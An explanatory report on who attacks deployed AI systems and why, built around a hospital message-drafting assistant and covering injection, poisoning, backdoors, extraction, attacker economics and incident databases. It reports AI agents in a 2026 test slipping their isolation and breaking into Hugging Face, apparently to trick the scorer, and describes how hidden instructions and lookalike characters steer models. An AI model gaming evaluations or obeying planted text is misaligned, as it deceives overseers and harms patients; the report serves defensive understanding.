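# Criminal attacks on AI systems used by hospitals, schools, governments and militaries: who attacks and why

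## What is a deployed AI system, and how can one be attacked?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to steal from, mislead or disable a computer system that uses an AI model. Hospitals, schools, government offices and armed forces all run such systems, for tasks ranging from drafting letters to sorting camera images. People attack them to make money, sway an automated decision in their own favour, spy, or stop a system they object to from working. This report is mainly about criminal attacks, though which acts the law punishes is a separate question. It also covers espionage, war and protest where spies, soldiers or activists attack the same systems as criminals, or where outsiders cannot tell which of them was responsible.

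A *deployed AI system* is an AI model in real use, together with its data, software, accounts, hardware and suppliers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) treats the model as one component of a larger system, and adds that an attacker who already has access to the computers will often find ordinary hacking more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that are common in the academic literature.

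### A hospital assistant and its parts

In April 2023, UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, began using an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' messages. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A patient writes to the clinic through an online portal, and each message falls into one of four classes: general questions, test results, medication, or paperwork. The software fills that class's template with the patient's question, facts from the record such as age, allergies and medicines, and the latest clinical note. It then sends the result to GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is a model that is trained on text and can answer and act on written instructions. GPT-4 returns a draft, which a doctor either edits or ignores and writes a reply from scratch.

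The doctors mostly ignored the drafts, using 1,327 of 7,605 (17.5%) and leaving only 2.6% unchanged or nearly so. That is a poor result for a labour-saving product, but it would have been a decent safeguard against tampering, because the doctors were rewriting almost everything. When nurses joined the trial, use rose to 35.8%.

Newer products rely less on that reader. Epic, which makes the record software UW Health uses, now sells AI agents, which are LLM-based programs that can take actions such as reading files, sending messages or running code. Hospitals can add their own policies and knowledge bases to custom agents, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported that Epic's agents have also been able to carry out tasks in other companies' programs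 since October 2026.

The example from here on is UW Health's design with those additions. The assistant reads patient messages, searches the records and the hospital's policy documents, drafts replies, and can book appointments.

| Part | In the hospital assistant | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The LLM that writes the drafts | Copy it, or swap in a tampered version |
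| Training data | The text the model learned from, perhaps including the hospital's own notes | Plant false medical claims before training |
| Reference documents | Records, incoming messages, referral letters, dosing policies | Hide instructions or false facts in a file the assistant will read |
| Instructions | The templates that tell the model how to answer | Read them to look for weak points, or rewrite them so that every draft changes |
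| Connected tools | The appointment book, email | Steer the assistant into sending, booking or cancelling something |
| Accounts and keys | Staff logins, and the API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service and bills the key's owner | Log in as a nurse, or run up charges on the hospital's account |
| Servers | Machines at the hospital or a cloud company | Copy files, lock them, or overload the service |
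| Suppliers | The record-software company, the model's developer, the authors of free software | Tamper with one product and reach every hospital that installs it |

### The main types of attack

*Intrusion* means entering a computer system without permission. A thief with a nurse's password can read whatever the nurse can read, without involving the model. An intruder who reaches the templates can do less visible harm by deleting one sentence, so that the drafts no longer mention drug interactions. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) separates software weaknesses, which would exist without any AI, from AI weaknesses, which arise only because of it. By this test, the stolen password is a software weakness. But editing the template would be pointless without a model that follows it, so the test classifies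 weaknesses better than it classifies attacks.

In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker compromises a supplier or a shared software component in order to reach its users. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models. Installation software fetched the malicious package in place of the real component, and it collected usernames and files from people's home directories and sent them out. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Opening one of those files could run the attacker's code. More malicious models appeared in early 2025. A hospital can fall victim to this kind of attack just by installing an update. TechTarget reports that more than 85% of Epic's customers use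 its AI in some form, so tampering at a supplier of that size could reach many hospitals at once.

The remaining types exploit how models learn or read. *Evasion* means altering an input so that a working model misjudges it. The textbook cases involve images, such as a stop sign marked so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit sign, but text can be altered too. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forbidden medical question that may get past a model's safeguards once someone replaces a few letters with Cyrillic lookalikes. In the hospital, the weak spot might be the step that sorts incoming messages. A patient who wants opioids could word a refill request so that it passes for paperwork, and the software would then build the draft from the wrong template, possibly without the medication list.

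*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in the text an LLM reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator. It works because an LLM receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an old database flaw that let people type commands into a form meant for data. The taxonomy calls the injection direct when the attacker is the system's user, and indirect when a third party plants the text in something the system will read later. In the hospital, a referral letter could contain a line telling the assistant to copy another patient's test results into its reply.

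*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes 216 simulated conversations between a patient and one of three commercial LLMs, half of them with injected instructions. The model made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with injection and in 4 of the 108 without it. Injected text that cited invented research led two of the three models to recommend thalidomide, which is notorious for causing birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Three larger models did the same in 14 of 15 attempts. These are laboratory results with models from 2025 or earlier, and no clinician reviewed the advice before it reached the patient. The researchers also used their own program to insert the text, which is the hardest step for an attacker.

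Much of this research is weak on how the injected text reaches the system. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of medical systems in which one or more LLMs reach a decision, starts with a record that already contains the injected text and treats how it got there as out of scope. Getting text to a hospital assistant is not very hard, though. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look. Patient portals are designed to let outsiders send text to the clinic. The text can also be hidden from staff. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) lists invisible characters, images and file metadata among the hiding places.

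What an attacker gains depends on the assistant's permissions. A patient who plants instructions in a message to the clinic will mostly spoil the reply to that message, unless the assistant can also see other people's records or act on its own. Emmie, Epic's assistant for patients, reads only what the patient could already see in the portal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic's Emmie in MyChart*. That limit would contain much of the damage. A hospital can also close some routes of attack. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) covers test attacks on a medical application by three routes: altered network requests, free-text fields in the record, and the metadata of X-ray records that the software retrieves. The redesigned application closed the first route by keeping anything supplied by the user's browser out of the prompt. The other two are harder to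 close because the assistant needs to read the record to be of much use. Vassilev and colleagues find no complete defence and suggest that designers plan for injection to happen, for instance by splitting work between models with different permissions.

*Data poisoning* means corrupting the data a model learns from or consults, so that its behaviour changes. Planting instructions in a model's reference documents is prompt injection, whereas planting false information there is poisoning. For example, an attacker who changes one figure in the hospital's dosing policy causes a wrong dose in every draft that relies on it. Poisoning the training data requires more planning, but perhaps not much false material. In an experiment by Alber and colleagues, reported by Goh and colleagues, a model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when misinformation made up just 0.001% of its training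 data.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or by directly changing the model's internal numbers. If the hospital's assistant had a backdoor, it would pass every acceptance test and draft sensible replies for months. Then, when a message contained a particular odd phrase, it would draft an approval for whatever the sender had asked for. Goh and colleagues cite research from the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived standard safety training, so a hospital that downloads a compromised model and tunes it for safety might not remove the backdoor.

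*Model extraction* means working out a model's design or internal numbers by sending it questions and studying the answers. The published results on commercial LLMs are partial. Vassilev and colleagues cite a team that recovered one layer of a network and the network's width. If a hospital had tuned a model on its own notes, a thief could copy some of what the hospital paid for and practice other attacks on the copy without being noticed. Taking the whole model file from a server is far quicker, but it counts as intrusion rather than model extraction.

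### What the victim loses

Security specialists sort attacks by whether the victim loses confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) or availability. Model extraction is a loss of confidentiality for the hospital. Evasion and most backdoors compromise integrity, although an attacker could also build a backdoor that leaks data. Data poisoning usually compromises integrity too, but enough of it can make a model useless to everyone, which is a loss of availability.

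Intrusion and supply-chain attacks can do all three kinds of harm, because an intruder inside the servers may copy the records, edit the templates, or lock the files and demand money. Demanding money to restore a system or to keep stolen data private is *extortion*. Prompt injection can also do all three, because planted text can make the assistant reveal a record, change its advice, or spend so long on a pointless task that the real work stops. Attackers can also disrupt availability without deceiving the system. Goh and colleagues describe attackers who repeatedly request an excessively long report on the same scan until other users cannot get through.

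Financial loss does not fit well into this scheme. If someone steals the hospital's API key and uses it for private work, the hospital has to pay for that use, but the records stay secret, the drafts stay correct and the assistant keeps running.

The current NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, starts from the same three losses but uses "privacy" in place of secrecy. It treats *predictive AI*, which sorts or scores things, separately from *generative AI*, which produces text or images. The hospital assistant can contain both, with a sorter in front of an LLM. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, which means getting around the restrictions the owner has placed on a system, as when a user talks a chatbot into answering something it should refuse. Supply-chain attacks have their own heading, which is a little awkward because a supply chain is a route of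 attack, while the other headings are kinds of harm.

The taxonomy's list of what an attacker must control is more useful for working out who could attack the hospital. *Query access* means being able to put questions to the model. *Resource control* means being able to change something the model will read, and any patient with a portal account can do this to a small extent. *Training data control* would belong to whoever collects or cleans the notes used for training. *Model control* means being able to change the model's internal numbers, as the supplier can. Goh and colleagues point out that privacy rules often push health care towards openly published models that run on local machines, and in that case the hospital's own technicians have model control too. Attackers also differ in knowledge, from *white-box* attackers, who know the whole system, to *black-box* attackers, who see little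 more than its answers.

The NIST classification by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It leaves ordinary break-ins to older classifications, so anyone who counted attacks on hospital AI by the NIST headings alone would miss intrusions that used a stolen password.

The NIST headings also overlap. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, object that model poisoning appears under three different code numbers and that two other entries describe the same attack from different angles. They instead sort attacks by technique, into eleven types. That list is probably better for an engineer, but a hospital manager will first want to know what has been lost after an attack, which is quicker to find in the NIST order.

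### AI as target and AI as tool

News reports often use "AI attack" for two different things. With *AI as target*, someone attacks an AI system. For example, a fraudster hides instructions in a referral letter so that the hospital's AI assistant gives away a patient's details. With *AI as tool*, someone uses AI to attack something else. The fraudster might have an LLM write a convincing email to the billing office, so that a clerk pays a false invoice. This second kind is not an attack on AI, and the hospital might not own any.

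AI can be both the tool and the target in one crime, as when an attacker uses the LLM-written email to trick an administrator into revealing the assistant's password, then uses the password to get into the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious email instructs the AI program that reads it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. If that program is one hospital's assistant, the attacker can use it to reach the next hospital.

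## Who attacks these systems, and what do they want?

Six kinds of attacker have reason to attack a deployed AI system: organised criminals, people the system assesses, insiders, hobbyists, opponents and states. They want different things but often use the same methods, so the method alone rarely identifies the attacker. For example, a nurse's password is useful to both spies and thieves.

### The attackers and their aims

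Organised criminals want money. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group's members collected customers' login details that were exposed online, used them to enter paid AI services, altered what those services would produce, and resold the access. Some members wrote the tools, while others adapted and sold them, often at several price levels. Buyers used the tools to make forbidden images, often sexual images or images of celebrities.

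Some attackers are people affected by the system's decisions who want a better outcome. They include the patient who words an opioid request to look like paperwork, and spammers, whose messages must get past a filter before anyone sees them. These attackers seldom need to break in, because the system is built to read what they send. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 interview study of people who work with machine-learning systems, found evidence of partly automated fraud against such systems well before hospitals had LLM assistants.

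Insiders already have permission to use the system, and they may want money or have a grudge. A hospital technician could sell a copy of the records, or change the dosing policy after being passed over for promotion. An insider could also work for a data supplier. Smith and Ingram point out that most organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough data themselves, so they use public or purchased data, which someone at the supplier could tamper with.

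Hobbyists want status or are curious whether an attack will work, and they may come away with only a screenshot. Academic researchers can look much the same from outside. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" attacks on AI, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. A recurring problem with these examples was that academics had carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against a live product, and it was unclear who else would want to do it.

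Opponents want to stop a system or discredit it. Some turn to *hacktivism* (computer attacks for a political or social cause), and others protest physically. Smith and Ingram list several aims that would suit opponents, such as slowing a system down, flooding it with false alarms or making it less accurate. Unlike a fraudster, an opponent may also want the public to notice the failure.

States want secrets or an advantage over a rival. A spy agency might use a ministry's AI assistant to copy the ministry's records, and an army might want the enemy's image-sorting software to overlook a tank. The state-linked cases in *A double-edged bleeding edge*, the security company Sophos' classification of AI threats, involve AI as a tool rather than a target, so they are weak evidence about how often states attack AI itself. In one, malicious software used an LLM to write commands for stealing data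 from Ukrainian government computers. In another, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an AI agent against about thirty government and infrastructure targets.

### How investigators infer a motive

Investigators infer motive from what attackers do and say, using evidence such as ransom notes, advertisements for stolen access, public statements, and messages that come out in court. Selling stolen access is fairly good evidence that the seller wants money. A ransom note is weaker evidence, because a saboteur can write one to hide their purpose. A public statement may come from someone who wants credit for an attack they had no part in.

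The Storm-2139 case shows how uneven this evidence can be. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and later named four, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. After a court order let Microsoft seize one of the group's websites, people in the group's chat channels speculated about who the defendants were. Suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers, blaming one another. One email accused the sellers of stealing keys and described a service with more than 3,500 users. Those claims may be true, but the email's author had an obvious interest in shifting blame.

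Microsoft's account comes from a company suing people it accuses of abusing its products. Its court complaint is more cautious in places, referring to "what appear to be stolen" Google keys. Within the network, the sellers wanted money and the buyers wanted images. The programmers' motives are harder to determine. Microsoft alleges that one defendant kept the code for his version of the tool on GitHub, a site where programmers often share work for free, so he may have wanted recognition as well as, or instead of, money.

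Even a record of an intruder's reasoning may not settle what it wanted. In July 2026, with no human attacker involved, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, the model library. This was not part of their task. The first explanation, in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents had gone to steal the test's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 agents had taken part, and they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so searching for solutions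 would have made little sense. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, but these were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

### When an attack pays

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, gives the standard economic account of crime. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders may have the same desires as other people but face different costs and benefits.

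For an attack on a computer system, a simple version of this idea is that the attack pays when

*p*·*V* > *c* + *q*·*F*

- *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds.
- *V* is what success is worth to the attacker.
- *c* is the cost of trying, including tools, the search for a target, and the time the attacker could have spent earning money elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance of punishment.
- *F* is how bad the punishment would be for the attacker, in the same units as *V*.

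An attacker can expect to gain *p*·*V* − *c* if they escape punishment, and *F* less if they don't. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives *p*·*V* − *c* − *q*·*F*, and the attack is worthwhile for the attacker if the result is above zero. Becker's notation uses *p* for the chance of conviction, which is *q* here, and has no separate chance that the offence fails.

In an invented example, a thief looks for API keys that hospitals have exposed by mistake, and another attacker wants to rewrite one hospital's templates so that its assistant steers patients towards a clinic that pays for referrals.

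| Invented attack | *p* | *V* | *p*·*V* | *c* | Expected gain per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key theft | 0.02 | $2,000 | $40 | $5 | $35 |
| Tailored tampering | 0.2 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | −$6,000 |
| Tailored tampering at a lower cost | 0.2 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

The tampering is ten times as likely to succeed as the key theft, and success is worth ten times as much, but at its original cost it loses money on average. It becomes profitable once the cost per attempt drops below $4,000. The key theft is profitable even though it fails 49 times out of 50. A thief who tried it on 1,000 hospitals would spend $5,000 and could expect about 20 working keys, worth $40,000 in total.

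LLMs may bring about that kind of drop. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that uses a similar formula: the profit per victim, times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. The attacker pays that cost only once, so a program with millions of users has always been a better target than one with a few hundred. If an LLM can do the work cheaply, obscure programs become worth attacking too, such as a clinic's custom-built AI assistant.

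### Why attackers prefer cheap routes

Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet most come to no harm in a given year. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). If attackers always found the weakest point in every defence, far more people would be victims. But someone who attacks in bulk needs a method that makes money on average, counting all the people it fails on. A dog's name may occasionally open a customer's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth.

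*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) separates attacks that scale from those that do not. An attack scales if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with mass email. An attack that needs research on each target does not scale, so the attacker has to choose targets well. Suppose one organisation in 10,000 would be profitable to attack this way, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit overall. The attacker must then find an outward sign that is 500 times as common among the profitable organisations as among the rest. For comparison, Herley calculates that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it, even after decades of work on the test.

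According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, tailored attacks need value that is visible and concentrated in a few targets. This probably protects ordinary people better than it protects public institutions. A large hospital is easy to find, and may have announced in a press release which AI products it uses.

Thieves who gain access must also find a way to profit from it. Herley notes that banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password still needs an accomplice to receive the money and send it on in a form the bank cannot recall. He argues that the supply of these accomplices limits the trade more than the supply of passwords does. A thief with a stolen API key avoids much of this difficulty by using the AI service directly or selling access to it.

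Attackers also prefer simple methods when they target AI models. Much of the academic work on evasion relies on *gradients*, which measure how small changes to an input would change a model's output. An attacker usually needs the model's internal numbers to compute them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for real attackers who had computed gradients and found none. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In the few others that the researchers examined closely, the phishers had used simple, decades-old tricks.

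This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses the elaborate ones. The sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A page that it confidently misclassified as safe would never have reached the researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their finding for software that detects network intrusions, but it cites them as its source, so it adds no independent support.

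An attacker can also work systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a malicious file, keeps whichever version comes closest to fooling the detector, and repeats. This takes more trial and error than using gradients, but it doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers.

For attackers, people's time may matter more than computing. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts but were the last of the leading teams to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who has to pay staff might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Yet of 88 papers on attacks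 and defences for machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

Some people who attack an AI system may not know that it contains AI. Facebook's spam defences, another case in Apruzzese and colleagues' work, have several layers, some of which use no machine learning. The early layers stop most bulk attacks. The spammer gets no immediate feedback and may never learn which layer blocked a message.

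These cases date from before LLM assistants were common. Attackers who prefer easy methods would probably turn to prompt injection long before gradient-based attacks, because planting a sentence in a referral letter requires no mathematics.

### Attackers who do not want money, and other limits

Becker counts the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so the formula can also cover people who do not want money. For them, *V* is the most they would give up, in money, time or risk, to be certain of the result. A patient who would pay $300 for an opioid prescription has a *V* of $300. That is a small sum, but the patient has only one clinic to deal with, does not need to search for a target, and can reword a message with almost no effort.

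If hobbyists enjoy the attempt itself, the enjoyment offsets their costs and can push *c* below zero, in which case an attack may be worthwhile even with almost no chance of success. Insiders have a high *p* and a low *c* because they already have access, but *q* may also be high, since an investigation would have few suspects.

The arguments about scale are less reassuring when the attackers are opponents or states. Herley applies the profit rule only to attackers who want money. Others have often achieved their goal once they get in, because they don't need to turn access into cash. An opponent may need only one embarrassing failure, and a spy agency may spend more on attacking a single ministry than any thief could make from it. These attackers still have limited budgets, so they too have a reason to try a stolen password before anything harder.

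A more basic weakness is that outsiders can rarely measure *V*. Almost any attack looks rational if we assume afterward that the attacker wanted the result badly enough. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting changes than for explaining single cases. If an attack becomes cheaper and nothing else changes, more people should find it worthwhile, whatever their reasons.

Attackers act on their estimates of *p* and *V*, which can be wrong. Herley complains that the press often describes cybercrime as a source of easy billions, while the most detailed study of spam put the worldwide income of all spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year. A newcomer who trusts the headlines may launch attacks that lose money, and the hospital still has to deal with them.

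Finally, the formula assumes that attackers are indifferent to risk, so doubling the chance of punishment deters them as much as doubling its severity. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. In his theory, this means offenders like taking risks, so they would accept some gambles that would not be worthwhile under the formula. Even a small chance of punishment could matter to a thief who attacks many targets. In the invented example, if the key thief regarded punishment as a loss of $50,000, a chance of about 1 in 1,400 per target would cancel the $35 gain. A thief in a country whose police will not cooperate may reasonably treat that chance as zero.

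## How many attacks are on record, and how far can the records be trusted?

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks on deployed AI systems. Several organisations publish lists that people quote as counts, but these lists include accidents and researchers' tests alongside criminal attacks. They also miss attacks that victims hide or never notice. The lists are good enough evidence that some kinds of attack happen, but weaker evidence of how often.

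### What the databases count

The largest public list of AI incidents is probably the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains from reports submitted by the public. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives its size in March 2026 as 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports. An incident is any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, so the total includes a driverless car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest to which face recognition contributed. Contributors can record an attacker's intent, but that field is optional and they fill it in inconsistently, so searching on it would not give the number of attacks.

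The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards based on news articles. AI software writes the summaries and explains why each event counts as an incident or a hazard. One entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, is filed as a single incident, although the Google report it covers describes many separate attackers in 2025 and 2026. Most of the entry is about attackers using AI to steal passwords and break into other systems, but it also mentions the theft of companies' AI data, where AI was the target.

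A third list, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), is much smaller. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in it. One entry that AVID (2023) lists as a vulnerability is actually a crime. Starting in 2018, two people in China fooled the face recognition on a local government's tax system and collected $77 million through false invoices. MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI, dates the same fraud to January 2020, according to PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware*, a repost of ATLAS data. Anyone who added up the databases by year could count this fraud twice, both times under the wrong starting year.

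### Crimes and exercises in ATLAS

MITRE, the American non-profit that runs ATLAS, labels its case studies as incidents or exercises. The tax fraud is an incident. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise, a test in which MITRE's own staff fooled a commercial face identification service.

The early cases give some idea of the mixture. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of the list from ATLAS's predecessor, has 11:

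| What happened | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders manipulated a live system | 3 | The tax fraud; users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse; someone who fed altered malicious files to VirusTotal, a file-checking service |
| Researchers or a company's own staff ran a test | 7 | Attacks on translation services, an email filter and antivirus software |
| A security company found an exposed server | 1 | Clearview AI's source code |

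Only the tax fraud is plainly a crime for profit. The Clearview case was a real security failure, but it did not involve a criminal.

The catalogue has grown a lot since then. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 case studies for September 2025, and EC-Council, which certifies security staff, gives a later total of 57. EC-Council calls them all "real-world", although some are exercises. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks from a dataset with ATLAS in its name. Those cannot be ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS has never had nearly that many.

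The growth also does not show that crime is rising at the same rate. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes easier submission, monthly releases, and a project with companies such as Microsoft and HCA Healthcare that contributed more than 20 new cases. Some submissions are companies' own tests. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that one came from the internal red team (a group that attacks systems to test them) at iProov, which sells face verification. Trend Micro, another security company, describes its submission as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack", which could mean either a crime or a test on realistic equipment.

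Since late 2025, MITRE has also graded each technique as Feasible (it has worked in research), Demonstrated (it has worked in a test on a realistic system) or Realized (a real attacker has used it). The grades help, but each covers only one step of an attack. Acquiring consumer hardware and downloading public AI models and data are both graded Realized, while reading the victim's technical blog is graded only Feasible (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). Some attacker has almost certainly read a company's blog, so a low grade may just mean that nobody has documented the step.

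### A study of 133 incidents

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 entries from the AI Incident Database into nine categories. According to its methods section, unreliable outputs and bias were the most common problems among incidents from 2019 to 2025, while academic work concentrated too much on adversarial attacks. People could cite this as evidence that most AI failures involve no attacker.

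In the results section, however, the 133 incidents date from 30 May to 17 November 2025, and the largest category is misuse, with 81 cases (61%). Unreliable outputs account for 36 (27%) and supply-chain problems for 7 (5%). Bias is rare in this version, which Huwyler attributes to organisations keeping such failures to themselves. The abstract also dates the incidents to 2025, so this version probably describes the actual sample, but the paper does not reconcile the two.

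In both versions, technical attacks on models appear to make up a small share of incidents. In the second, poisoning, privacy, bias, drift (a model getting worse as the world changes), theft of intellectual property and adversarial attacks together account for only the 9 incidents outside the three largest categories. Adversarial attacks, which here include evasion and model extraction, therefore make up at most 7% of the total.

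The 7% figure leaves out some attacks on AI, because Huwyler's misuse category includes prompt injection, which targets an AI system, alongside deepfakes and disinformation, which use AI against people. Without a breakdown of the 81 cases, attacks on AI could number anywhere from a handful to well over half the sample. I would use the study only for the narrow point about adversarial attacks.

### Google's findings on AI as a target

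Companies that investigate break-ins see incidents that newspapers never report. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that the most capable models, known as frontier models, remained "highly resilient to direct compromise". Attackers were instead targeting the software around them, such as the libraries that connect a model to other programs and the "skills" that give an AI agent new abilities. In one example, people distributed malicious packages disguised as skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. In another, a criminal group known as TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to several companies' LLMs.

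This fits the economic argument that attackers prefer cheap methods, but Google's sources limit its value as evidence. Google drew on its own research, activity it saw in its Gemini models, and the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business. Organisations call Mandiant when they know or suspect that someone has broken in. If a planted sentence made a hospital's AI assistant give one patient a slightly wrong answer, the hospital would probably not call anyone.

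The other weakness is that the meaning of "direct compromise" is unclear. The same report describes attackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert so that it would help them look for software flaws, which Google calls a simple form of prompt injection. Since Google counts this as manipulation of a frontier model, its claim of resilience seems to mean only that it had seen no breakthrough in getting past such models' central protections. In February, Google had also reported frequent model extraction, which targets the model itself, but had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups.

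Google's September report focused more on what intruders were stealing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, extortionists had stolen models, prompts and source code and threatened to publish them, with healthcare organisations among the victims. Spies also sought AI research at medical and military institutions. The criminals still got in by familiar methods, tampering with shared software packages and hiding malicious files in the folders of AI coding assistants.

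The November report added similar cases. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes intruders who hijacked companies' cloud accounts to use their paid AI services, in one case by exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* describes others who broke into cryptocurrency firms and changed a coding assistant's configuration files so that opening the assistant could install a backdoor. These cases support the May finding about surrounding software but make it less reassuring, because a thief who has the account or the model file doesn't need to defeat the model's protections.

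### A forecast from 2020

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop held before LLM assistants were common. Academics, police, officials and company staff rated possible AI-related crimes by harm to victims, profit to criminals, how achievable they were, and how hard they would be to defeat. AI is a target in three of the crimes.

| Crime | Rating in 2020 | The experts' reasoning | What people have recorded since |
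|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | Very harmful and profitable, though attackers may need inside knowledge | Mostly theft of data and access, rather than large-scale disruption |
| Data poisoning | Medium | Potentially profitable, but trusted data is hard to change | Few cases |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Mostly useful for small crimes | At least one very large fraud |

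The workshop's experts imagined criminals causing blackouts or traffic jams by attacking the AI that controlled power or traffic. The criminals in Google's 2026 reports mainly wanted passwords, paid AI access and data they could hold to ransom. Stealing these takes less knowledge of the victim's AI than disrupting it would, so the experts may have been right that the need for such knowledge is an obstacle and still ranked disruption too high.

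The low number of poisoning cases matches the forecast but only weakly supports it, because successful poisoning is hard to detect. The reason the experts gave is also less convincing now. They expected frequent scrutiny to protect trusted data, but the medical experiment by Alber and colleagues needed so little false material that a reviewer could easily overlook it.

The workshop seems to have underestimated the profits from fooling face recognition. The Chinese tax fraud had already begun two years before the forecast appeared. One fraud can't establish the average profit, and the fraudsters fooled face recognition to get into the tax system but made the $77 million from false invoices. Still, the case shows that the profit from fooling face recognition depends on what it protects.

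### Why the records mislead

Victims have reasons to stay silent. A hospital that admits to an attack may lose patients' trust or face lawsuits, and an extortionist has no reason to publicise a payment. Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks on AI go unreported. Others go undetected for a long time. CyberScoop reports that spies who targeted medical research stayed inside some networks for more than a year, and that Google thinks the known victims are probably a fraction of the total.

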